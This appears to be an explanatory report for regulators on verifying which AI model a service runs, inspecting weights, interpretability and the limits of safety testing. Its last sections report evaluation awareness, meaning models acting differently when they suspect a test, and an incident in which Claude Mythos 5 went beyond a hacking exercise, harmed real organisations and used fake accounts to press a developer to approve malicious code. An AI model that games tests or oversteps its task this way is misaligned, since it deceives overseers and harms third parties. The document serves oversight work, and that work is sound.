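- the numerical format of the calculations, including any compression of the cache (the model's working memory of the conversation)
- the tokeniser and the inference code, with version numbers
- a hash of the system prompt, filters and tool settings
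- the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model chooses its words
- the types of chip that run the model
- any other model that answers some of the requests, and the rule for sending requests to it

Some system prompts include the date or the customer's name, so their hashes would change constantly. The provider can register the template instead and record what it filled in. Listing a version lets officials know what they are comparing, but it doesn't settle whether that version needs a new approval.

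### Why the same model can give different answers

Even in its registered configuration, a model may answer the same question differently at different times. Some of this variation is deliberate. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the inference code usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The random numbers come from a starting number called a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can repeat the random choice.

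The rest comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding 0.4 again still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums into parts, and the order in which they add the parts can depend on how many other customers' requests they are handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. The model produced 80 different answers, although it was set to choose the most likely token every time.

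Verifiers allow for this by setting a tolerance. They run the registered model on several honest set-ups, measure how much the results differ, and flag only larger differences. Karvonen and colleagues did this with two types of chip and several ways of dividing the work between chips, and evaluated their method at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. For one model, switching to a popular alternative program for running it changed the results about as much as compressing the cache did. They excluded that program from the honest set-ups, because a tolerance wide enough to include it could also have let a provider compress the cache undetected. Officials will face the same choice and should publish the list of acceptable set-ups before anyone is accused of departing from it.

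A tolerance may eventually be unnecessary. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that ordinary inference software gives bit-for-bit identical results if the verifier matches the provider's chip type, software versions, numerical format, division of work and number of requests processed together. The exceptions were some quantised models whose code added numbers in an unpredictable order. Most of these settings rarely change, so the provider would only have to log one extra number at each step, the batch size. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicted every bit of a full pass through a 4-billion-parameter model on several Nvidia chips. A verifier may therefore not need the provider's hardware, although nobody has yet shown this for a model of Heron's size.

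### Methods for a model on someone else's servers

| Method | What the verifier must trust | Cost | Largest model in published tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The chip's manufacturer, and that nobody has tampered with the chip | Usually under 10 percent of speed | About 30 billion parameters on one H100 chip |
| Re-running logged requests | The log and the verifier's copy of the model | Little for the provider; one pass through the model per sampled request | About 30 billion |
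| Tests on outputs | That auditors get the same service as customers | Often under $1 per audit | 70 billion |
| Proof of inference | The cryptography and the checking program | 41 to 94 times the normal computing | 400 billion |
| Proof of training | The same | Minutes for a small part of a run | 13 billion, for a single step |

### Attestation by secure hardware

Some chips can sign a statement about the software they are running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on recent Nvidia chips. The server starts in a protected mode that encrypts its memory, so that even the owner's operating system can't read or alter its contents. The hardware computes a hash of the software loaded at launch and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A remote verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with the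 expected one.

A regulator also needs the approved software to hash the weights and configuration as it loads them and include the hashes in the signed statement. Otherwise the provider could run approved code with an unapproved model. The server must sign each answer with a key that never leaves the protected area, or the provider could attest one server and answer customers from another.

Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data as it moves between the main processor and the AI chip. *EnclaveX* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's H200 and found that the slowdown shrank with larger batches and longer inputs, which suits a busy service. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested models of up to 30 billion parameters on a single chip.

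Heron would need several chips, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the older H100 leaves its own memory and the direct links between chips unencrypted. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts the links. But *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers in May 2026, still judged current systems generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. It also warned that they offer limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip. A provider keeps its chips in its own building, so a regulator that distrusts the provider would also need sealed enclosures or inspections.

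Providers have their own reasons to adopt attestation. Anthropic is developing it to protect its weights from theft and keep its customers' data private, so a regulator may be able to use equipment that companies would install anyway.

### Re-running a sample of requests

A verifier with a copy of the registered model can check the provider's answers by rerunning some of its requests. The copy could be in escrow or in a third party's secure environment. The provider logs every request with its answer, seed and settings, and gives the verifier a hash of the log. The verifier picks requests at random only after receiving the hash, so the provider can't alter the entries it knows will be checked.

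The verifier feeds the question and the provider's finished answer into the model together, and the model calculates the token it would have produced at every position at once. This is often three to five times faster than generating the answer again token by token. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly when the provider and verifier used the same seed. Where a token differed, they measured how far it scored below the verifier's choice, and averaged this over many tokens.

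The method detected a copy of the model with weights rounded to half a byte each almost perfectly within 300 tokens (a few paragraphs). Detecting a compressed cache took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The hardest change to detect was a slight increase in randomness in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model tested. The basic score could not reliably distinguish this from ordinary variation across different chips, but a few thousand tokens were enough when the verifier used the same chips and software as the provider.

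Providers can make checking faster by also saving a short summary of the model's internal calculations. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposed such summaries to reveal changes to the model, the prompt or the precision. Karvonen and colleagues found TOPLOC poor at detecting small changes such as quantisation, and designed a different summary that could detect 4-bit weights from two tokens. But neither summary proves that the model wrote the text. A provider could write an answer with another program, run it through the registered model and save a summary that passes the check. This would save no money, since the provider would still have to run the full model, but someone who wanted to tamper with the answers might do it.

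Agents are harder to re-run because they use web pages and other tools whose contents change. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) suggests recording what each outside source returned and using the recording in the check. Its procedure also repeats each step several times and compares the median difference with the tolerance, so that an honest provider doesn't fail the check because of one unlucky run.

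A mismatch may be accidental. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that a bug had degraded its service for weeks by preventing the most likely tokens from being chosen, and some English-speaking users got Thai or Chinese characters in their answers. Re-running the same prompts on the registered model would have detected this, as it would detect fraud.

### Testing outputs alone

When the provider won't share logs, an auditor can still pose as a customer. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), an early study of this approach, sent about 25 prompts to a service, collected ten answers to each on average, and did the same with a trusted copy of the model. It then counted the positions at which two answers to the same prompt had the same character or token.

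Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree at 12 positions on average, two from the service agree at 14, and one from the trusted copy and one from the service agree at 9. The test adds the first two numbers and subtracts twice the third, which gives 12 + 14 − 18 = 8. If the same model wrote all the answers, the three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to zero. To decide how far from zero is suspicious, the auditor repeats the calculation many times with both sets of answers taken from the trusted copy.

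In simulations, the test typically caught a quantised or watermarked model about three times in four (a median power of 77.4 percent), with false alarms 5 percent of the time. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial services, run by nine companies, that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven of the services, or 35 percent, differed from the weights Meta had published, and some differed as much as a completely different model would have. Only two of the companies had disclosed changes that would affect the answers.

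A bug or an undisclosed sampling setting can also cause a service to fail the test, so these results don't show that a third of the market was cheating, although a customer might want to know about those problems too. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and states that the company did not know about the study before its release.

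A provider trying to avoid detection would substitute a cheaper model on only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) tested for this with models of about 30 billion parameters. Its method scores how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. Honest settings, such as a higher temperature (which makes word choice more random), tend to make all the answers more surprising, so the method adjusts for that shift before counting the answers that still look odd. With 200 requests and 10 percent substitution, it had at least a 69 percent chance of catching the provider in 13 of 16 settings, and it wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services no more than 7 percent of the time. The test by Gao and colleagues and the rank-based test caught nothing at 10 percent substitution once adjusted to tolerate the same range of honest settings.

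But even *API-TAIL* failed completely in one realistic case, when the developer's own platform substituted the previous release of the same model and ran it with ordinary settings. The method also requires the advertised model's weights to score the answers. For a closed model, officials could instead collect reference answers when they approve it and compare later answers with them, as Gao and colleagues suggest for detecting changes over time.

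Detection also depends on the choice of prompt. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a 4-bit copy of a very small model answered 10 percent of requests in place of the original. About 72 requests were enough to detect the swap when the prompts allowed many different answers. With prompts that produced nearly the same answer every time, the test flagged the copy only slightly more often than it raised false alarms. A provider that recognises an auditor's prompts could also send them to the real model, so audits should look like ordinary traffic.

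### Proofs of inference

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says that judging a model from its output alone is unreliable, and offers a cryptographic proof instead. The provider first publishes a commitment, which works like a hash of the weights. It then supplies a proof with each answer that the committed weights produced that answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, because it is "zero-knowledge", meaning that it reveals nothing except that the statement being proved is true.

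Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, can prove that an answer came from Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100 chip handles about 110 tokens a second. Checking a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. The commitment takes 39 minutes to make and then covers roughly 16 million requests, so an official could watch the provider make it from the registered file. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

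Proving an answer still takes 72 to 94 times the computing of a normal answer. That is too much for a provider to do for every request, but it could prove a random sample that the regulator chooses. The cryptography also doesn't remove the need to trust the software. Anthropic used the proof-checking language Lean to verify the protocol, but doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working program all match.

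*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system and notes a more important limit of FlashProve. By default, each FlashProve proof covers only the most likely next token after a given text. An optional setting checks a whole reply, but against a looser standard. Sable proves the entire reply, including the random choices and the decision to stop, for models of about 32 billion parameters. It takes 41 to 50 times as long as a normal answer, and a 4,096-token request costs about 6 cents. But its proofs leak a little information about the weights, and after about 20,000 proofs a closed model would no longer be secret.

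Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because cryptographic proofs can't easily handle rounding. This brings back the first error of the hash. For one model, Solberg found that the whole-number version's first choice of token matched the ordinary version's at only 86.3 percent of positions. For two other models, the whole-number version scored within 2 percentage points of the ordinary one on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. A provider that wants to use proofs has to serve the whole-number version to customers, and officials should register and test that version.

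Checking only part of the calculation takes much less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the provider commit to all the steps of a calculation and then reveal a few that the verifier picks. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 6 milliseconds, whereas an older system needed 388 seconds for a full proof. However, the provider has to reveal the weights used in the chosen steps, and the verifier could miss a small deviation in the other steps.

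### Proofs of training

None of these methods shows how a model was trained. A proof of training would show that a particular procedure, applied to particular data, produced the registered weights.

Researchers can so far prove only small pieces of this. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving takes 16 to 131 seconds for a 512-token passage, on models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Heron, by comparison, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) puts the previous state of the art at one fine-tuning step on a 13-billion-parameter model.

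Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose checking random moments of a training run instead of all of it. The developer would publish hashes of its data, starting weights and training plan in advance, and hashes of intermediate results during the run. A device on the network would independently record the traffic between machines. An auditor could then pick any step and demand a proof that the declared plan produced those results. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run, and that a working prototype is about three years away. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, which are both now common in frontier AI.

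### How many requests to re-run

Suppose Heron's provider secretly sends 1 percent of requests to a cheaper model, and an auditor re-runs a random sample from the log. Each request has a 99 percent chance of being genuine, so the chance that n requests are all genuine is 0.99^n. For a 95 percent chance of including at least one substitute, the auditor needs

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

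or 299 requests. The answer is the same whether Heron handles a million requests a month or a billion. At 10 percent substitution 29 requests are enough, and at 0.1 percent the auditor needs 2,995.

The check takes little computing. If each request and its answer total 1,000 tokens, one pass through Heron takes about 8 × 10^14 operations, and 299 passes take 2.4 × 10^17. A server with eight chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would finish in about 75 seconds once the model had loaded.

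This assumes that the check detects every substitute in the sample. If it detects only 80 percent of them, perhaps because the cheaper model often gives the same short answers, the effective rate falls from 1 percent to 0.8 percent and the sample must grow to 373.

False alarms matter more. If the check wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine answers, an honest provider also has a 95 percent chance of at least one flag in 299 requests. To keep that chance below 5 percent, the check can wrongly flag only about one genuine answer in 6,000. A practical way to achieve this is to rerun the few flagged requests with the exact chip type, software and batch size that the provider logged, before counting them as failures. If Cankaya is right, a genuine answer should then match bit for bit.

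The provider could also cheat by leaving the substituted requests out of the log. The auditor can detect this by sending 299 requests from ordinary customer accounts, spread across times, languages and types of customer, and checking that all of them appear in the log. If the provider substitutes and hides 1 percent of all traffic, there is again a 95 percent chance that at least one of the auditor's requests will be missing. A provider that did this through three monthly audits would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of going undetected in all three.

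## What code and weights reveal about a learned model

Once officials have confirmed that a file is the registered model, they can examine it. They will learn a good deal about how the developer made Heron and runs the service, but much less about what Heron will do in future, because its behaviour comes from calculations that nobody wrote and that researchers can only partly explain.

### What an inspector can find

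| Material | What an inspector can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Training data, and the code that selects it | What Heron learned from, and whether that included the questions testers later asked it |
| Training objectives | Which results the developer rewarded, such as correct answers or users' approval |
| Safety training | Which requests the developer trained Heron to refuse, with how many examples and in which languages |
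| Filters and system prompt | Which subjects the service blocks, and which standing instructions users never see |
| Routing code and server records | Whether customers get versions that are not on the register |
| Change history | Who changed each part, when, and who approved it |

An inspector can find all of this without interpreting the weights. Suppose the developer has told the regulator that it trained Heron to refuse requests for help with poisons. The inspector opens the safety training set and finds 40,000 examples, nearly all in English and none in Portuguese. She can't tell from this how Heron would answer a request in Portuguese, since training in one language often carries over to others, but she now knows to test it.

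The change history can explain an incident quickly. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. The company said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation and got around its review process. An inspector with the prompt and its history could have found the cause in minutes, while the weights would not have helped. But an administrator can rewrite a change history, so a regulator should regularly collect a hash of it.

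Training objectives can be a warning sign. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users, and later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An inspector who read the training code would have seen the new reward and might have worried about it. But OpenAI's engineers knew about the reward, and most of their tests before release had looked good.

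### Why there is no list of behaviours

Training code is a procedure for finding weights, and the only reliable way to learn which weights it will produce is to run it. As with the loan rule, the decisions can change even if the code doesn't.

Heron's weights determine its answers, but they have no labels, unlike the four weights in the loan model. Reading all 400 billion at one per second would take about 12,700 years and teach the reader little. Nearly every weight multiplies the result of an earlier calculation, so its effect depends on billions of others. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, this makes it "hard to certify that a model is truly safe".

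Even a small learned model can be hard to explain. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) used two methods to explain why a diabetes model gave a 30-year-old patient a 23.5 percent chance of having the disease. SHAP, a popular method, found that the patient's age had raised the figure, while the paper's own method found that age had lowered it. The results differ because SHAP estimates how the prediction would change if the age were different, and the paper's method estimates how someone guessing the prediction should adjust the guess after learning the age. A provider explaining a decision to a regulator could pick whichever answer looked better, so the regulator should specify the method.

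An inspector also needs a specification to compare the model with. Reviewers of the slot machine Tin Lantern could catch a line of code that turned jackpots into near misses, because the payout calculations defined which results were jackpots. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents on how their models should behave, but these rely on words like "harmful" that call for judgement, and they can't cover most requests in advance. No general-purpose model has a complete specification, so officials who understood the weights perfectly would still disagree about which behaviours were faults.

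### Toyota's throttle code, reviewed twice

Reviews of ordinary source code can fail too. After American drivers reported that their Toyotas had sped up by themselves, the road safety regulator NHTSA asked NASA whether the electronic throttle could be the cause. More than 30 specialists investigated, focusing mainly on the 2005 Camry, and had unrestricted access to the throttle's design and source code.

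NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) describes how the agency examined more than 280,000 lines of code with several automated tools, modelled the critical functions, and tested six cars whose owners had complained. NASA found no way for the software to open the throttle by itself without leaving a trace, but warned that this "does not mean it could not occur". The U.S. Department of Transportation stated the conclusion more firmly, announcing that NASA and NHTSA had identified no electronic cause of dangerous incidents.

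The appendix on software shows that much was still uncertain. In three places the code was recursive, meaning that a function could call itself through a chain of other functions. The automated tools could not follow the recursion, and NASA's engineers traced only one of the three cases by hand, leaving the others unanalysed. Recursion can be dangerous because each call uses part of a fixed area of memory called the stack, and an overflowing stack can overwrite other data. Toyota's tool estimated maximum stack use at 1,688 of 4,096 bytes, or 41 percent, but according to its manual, the tool could not handle recursion.

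A second review came out of *Bookout v. Toyota*, a lawsuit over a 2007 crash in Oklahoma that killed a passenger and injured the driver. Michael Barr, the plaintiffs' software expert, and his colleagues studied the code in a secure room over about 18 months. Barr's *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis* put stack use at 94 percent, higher than Toyota's estimate, partly because Toyota had left out about 350 functions. Barr also found that the main processor's memory lacked the error correction NASA had believed it had.

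Barr concluded that one corrupted bit could stop a program he called Task X, which set the throttle and ran most of the safeguards against a stuck throttle. When this happened in a road test, the car accelerated for 30 seconds before any safeguard acted.

The jury found that electronic defects had caused the crash and awarded $3 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in sudden acceleration death case* (2013). Toyota settled the next day, before the jury could decide on punitive damages, as Claims Journal's *Toyota Settles Acceleration Case After $3M Verdict* (2013) reported. In 2015 NHTSA called Barr's theories unproven and said they applied to a different vehicle from the one at issue, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *NHTSA Denies Toyota Unintended Acceleration Defect Petition*, which is critical of the decision. The agency also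 turned down a request to make Toyota correct the software and recall the cars, in its *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2016).

The two reviews disagree less about the code than the verdict suggests. NASA looked for proof that electronics had caused the reported incidents and didn't find it. Barr argued only that a software failure was more likely than the other explanations for one crash. He made a good case that the software could fail dangerously, but a weaker one that it had failed that day. He admitted he could not be certain which defect was responsible, because restarting the car erased the evidence. His theory also required that the driver had a foot on the brake when Task X stopped and never fully lifted it, because otherwise a safeguard would have acted.

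NASA's access was also less complete than it seemed. According to Barr, NASA never received the code for a second chip that monitored the main processor. The supplier, Denso, had written that code, and Toyota had no copy. A power to demand source code should therefore extend to a provider's suppliers, such as a company that makes the filters for an AI service. Reviewers should also recalculate any important figure the provider gives them.

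In *Firmware Forensics*, an article for lawyers, Barr advises asking for the developer's list of known faults, which may be more useful than the code. He found that Toyota had no system for tracking bugs.

Still, Barr could name an unprotected variable, explain what would happen if it changed, and describe a missing check that would have cost nothing per car to add. Nobody can yet do the equivalent for a frontier model as a whole. For Heron, an inspector would have to find which of its 400 billion weights produce a bad behaviour and work out what their values should be.

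### Proving a property of a network

For some small neural networks, a regulator can ask for formal verification. This is a mathematical proof that the network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated range, not only for the inputs tested.

Suppose a network sets the power of a heater, in kilowatts, from a sensor reading x between 0 and 1. It has two neurons, which are small units of calculation. Each multiplies its input by a weight, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive or zero if it isn't:

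A = max(0, 2x − 1)

B = max(0, 1 − x)

power = A + B

The safety rule is that the power must never exceed 1.5 kilowatts. A quick method finds the largest possible value of each neuron separately. Neuron A can reach 1 when x is 1, and neuron B can reach 1 when x is 0, so the power can't exceed 2 kilowatts. This limit is correct but too high to prove the rule.

A better method considers separately the readings at which A is off and on:

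- If x is 0.5 or less, A is zero and the power is 1 − x, which is at most 1.
- If x is more than 0.5, the power is (2x − 1) + (1 − x) = x, which is also at most 1.

The power therefore never exceeds 1 kilowatt, and the rule holds for every possible reading, including those no tester would have tried. If training had produced 4x in neuron A instead of 2x, the power would reach 3 kilowatts at x = 1. A verification tool would report that reading as a counterexample, and the developer could fix the network.

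Verifying a network is difficult because each neuron that can be either on or off can double the number of cases. A network with 300 such neurons could have 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying networks of these neurons is NP-complete. Anyone can check a counterexample quickly, but every known method of finding one, or of proving that none exists, can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case.

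Many real networks are easier to verify than the worst case, because a tool can show that most neurons stay either on or off throughout the input range and can rule out large groups of cases at once. Katz and colleagues proved several safety properties of experimental 300-neuron networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Since 2022, an annual competition for verification tools has included an image classifier with 138 million weights. At that size the property being checked is narrow, typically that a slight change to one picture won't change its label.

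Heron has about 2,900 times as many weights as that classifier. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible 20-token prompts. Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to turn a rule such as "never explain how to make a nerve agent" into a mathematical condition on the output. The developer could train another model to classify whether an answer breaks the rule, but the proof would then cover only that model's classifications, including its mistakes.

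Regulators should therefore ask for proofs where the network is small and engineers can state the rule in numbers, as with a controller for a heater, a pump or a brake. With a general-purpose model, formal verification is more useful for the ordinary software around it, such as the code that controls which tools an agent may use.

### What researchers can read from neurons

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a network do. By 2023, many had concluded that neurons were too confusing to study one at a time. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding" and gave the example of a neuron in an image model that fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers instead trained a second model to separate the first model's activity into clearer concepts, and studied those.

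Work published in autumn 2026 suggests that this view was too pessimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and calls each a pole. He estimates that roughly 90 percent of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023, which used an older model and weaker tools, had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

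Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and explains that the 90 percent figure depends on judgement. One neuron, for example, fires strongly for the *Titanic* and weakly for other voyages and steam engines. The neuron has one job or several, depending on how weak a response the researcher counts.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, tested such descriptions on another Qwen model. AI agents experimented on each neuron and described in words what it did. A second model, given only the description, predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, compared with random text.

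A description can pass this test and still give many false alarms. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the predictor is wrong 5 percent of the time whether or not the neuron fires. In 100,000 passages, the predictor would correctly flag 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires and wrongly flag 4,995 others.

Anthropic has studied both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to an answer. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. For example, one neuron fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the word "John" in both cases.

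They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually means changing many neurons, although most of them represent related concepts. Their readings come from the J-lens, a tool that estimates the concepts a model is using partway through its calculation. Some of its readings are poor, but Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates* that discards much of the noise.

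Understanding most neurons one at a time doesn't make the whole model easy to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. An inspector explaining a 1,000-token answer from the largest model would have about 286 million neuron outputs to consider. She would need software to examine most of them, and would then have to check the software.

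### What an inspector could conclude from them

An inspector with white-box access could already investigate a specific suspicion by examining neurons. She could find the neurons that fire when Heron discusses explosives, switch them off, and see whether its answers change. If they do, she has evidence that those neurons help cause the behaviour.

An auditor could compare two versions of a model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. This helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden. A regulator that wants to use the method should have providers keep the earlier version as well as the one on sale.

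The same study also shows how an inspector could challenge a provider's safety claim. Some developers use "unlearning", which is further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had been trained this way to remove cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead. A provider might truthfully report that its model now fails a hacking test, while an inspector could show that the knowledge can still be recovered. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it further.

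Neurons are less useful for detecting harmful text. In the same study, they generally did better than keyword searches but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

None of these methods would let an inspector certify that Heron has no dangerous behaviour. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and so about 3.3 million poles. If Cammarata's estimate holds for all of them, about 65,000 poles (2 percent) would be unexplained. A harmful behaviour might depend on a few of those, or on an unusual combination of neurons that each have a clear description. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response to Goodfire's work, recalls that one original aim of interpretability was to predict harmful behaviour before anyone had seen it. Describing what a neuron does in known text is only a first step towards that. Theorists have also proved that,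 under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviour cannot be found efficiently even by someone with all the code and weights.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand models completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now concentrates on catching misbehaviour as it happens and tracing its causes, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so an investigator who reads only its written reasoning may miss what led to an action.

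Interpretability would probably be most useful to regulators after an incident, when they would know which answer or action went wrong. If they had the exact version of the model and the logs, they could rerun the model and examine the neurons that were active.

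## Testing behaviour and how much access helps

Before anything has gone wrong, officials have to judge Heron mainly by how it behaves in tests. A failure is fairly easy to interpret because it shows that Heron can fail, but a clean result is harder. Officials will see many clean results, since few providers will submit a model that has failed their own tests.

### What a clean result allows

Suppose testers send Heron n requests, picked independently and at random from the kinds of request customers make, and see no failures. If Heron fails on a fraction p of such requests, the chance of n clean answers is (1 − p)^n. By the usual 95 percent standard, testers can rule out any p that would make this chance less than 5 percent. The highest rate they can't rule out is therefore given by

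(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln 0.05 / n ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean trials, Heron could still be failing on 0.1 percent of requests. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. The table gives the limit for a service that answers 100 million requests a day.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still possible | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 percent | 1,000,000 |
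| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001 percent | 1,000 |
| 300 million | 0.000001 percent | 1 |

Whether 100,000 failures a day are tolerable depends on the kind of failure. A regulator might accept that many clumsy translations, but not even one usable recipe for a nerve agent. Random testing can't give enough assurance about such recipes, because lowering the limit to one failure a day would take as many tests as the service handles requests in three days.

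Testers therefore also search for failures with the prompts they think most likely to get past the safeguards. They find more failures per hour this way, but the 3/n rule no longer applies because the prompts aren't a sample of ordinary use. If they find nothing, officials know only that those testers couldn't get past the safeguards in the time they had.

If one of the 3,000 random trials fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 0.16 percent. A provider might then fix that fault, repeat the same 3,000 requests and report a clean result. Officials should insist on new requests, because the provider has adjusted Heron to pass the old ones.

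The 3/n rule assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it.

### Whether the tests resemble real use

The inspector who found no Portuguese examples in Heron's safety training had good reason to doubt the first assumption. If 1 percent of Heron's requests are in Portuguese and it fails on 5 percent of those, it fails 50,000 times a day in Portuguese, and an English test of any length would find none of these failures. A random sample of 3,000 real requests would include about 30 in Portuguese and have a 78 percent chance of catching at least one failure.

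Repetition causes a similar problem. If testers write 30 prompts and try 100 slightly different wordings of each, they get 3,000 answers but perhaps little more information than they would from 30 independent trials, for which the limit is about 10 percent.

Before release, testers can only guess what customers will ask. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that people change how they use a system in response to what it does, and find uses that nobody planned. Their example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users taught it to post abuse. They also note that teachers and programmers use the same model for different work, so a good average can hide poor results in one field. For a new version of an existing service, the best sample of what customers will ask is probably last month's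 requests, with personal details removed.

### Models that recognise a test

The second assumption failed for Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected the laboratory test and reduced emissions during it. A language model can recognise a test without being programmed to, because its training data includes a great deal about how people test AI and many tests look artificial.

Anthropic has measured evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, in Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of the company's automated tests, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to one of its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports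 that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

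### Why awareness does not prove changed behaviour

A model's suspicion that it is being tested makes the test misleading only if the model is suspicious more often in tests than in real conversations and acts differently when it is suspicious. A model that thinks nearly every conversation might be a test will treat testers and customers alike. A model can also recognise a test and carry on as usual, as Anthropic asks Claude to do in its published principles.

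If both are true, however, the effect can be large. Suppose Heron suspects a test in 96 percent of tests but only 10 percent of real conversations, and that it never fails when it suspects a test and fails 0.5 percent of the time when it doesn't.

- In tests, the failure rate is 0.04 × 0.5 percent = 0.02 percent.
- In real use, it is 0.9 × 0.5 percent = 0.45 percent.

Testers who ran 3,000 trials would have a 55 percent chance of seeing no failures. If they saw none, they would report an upper limit of 0.1 percent on the failure rate, or 100,000 failures a day, while customers were experiencing 450,000.

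Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left internet access on, as was then its standard practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

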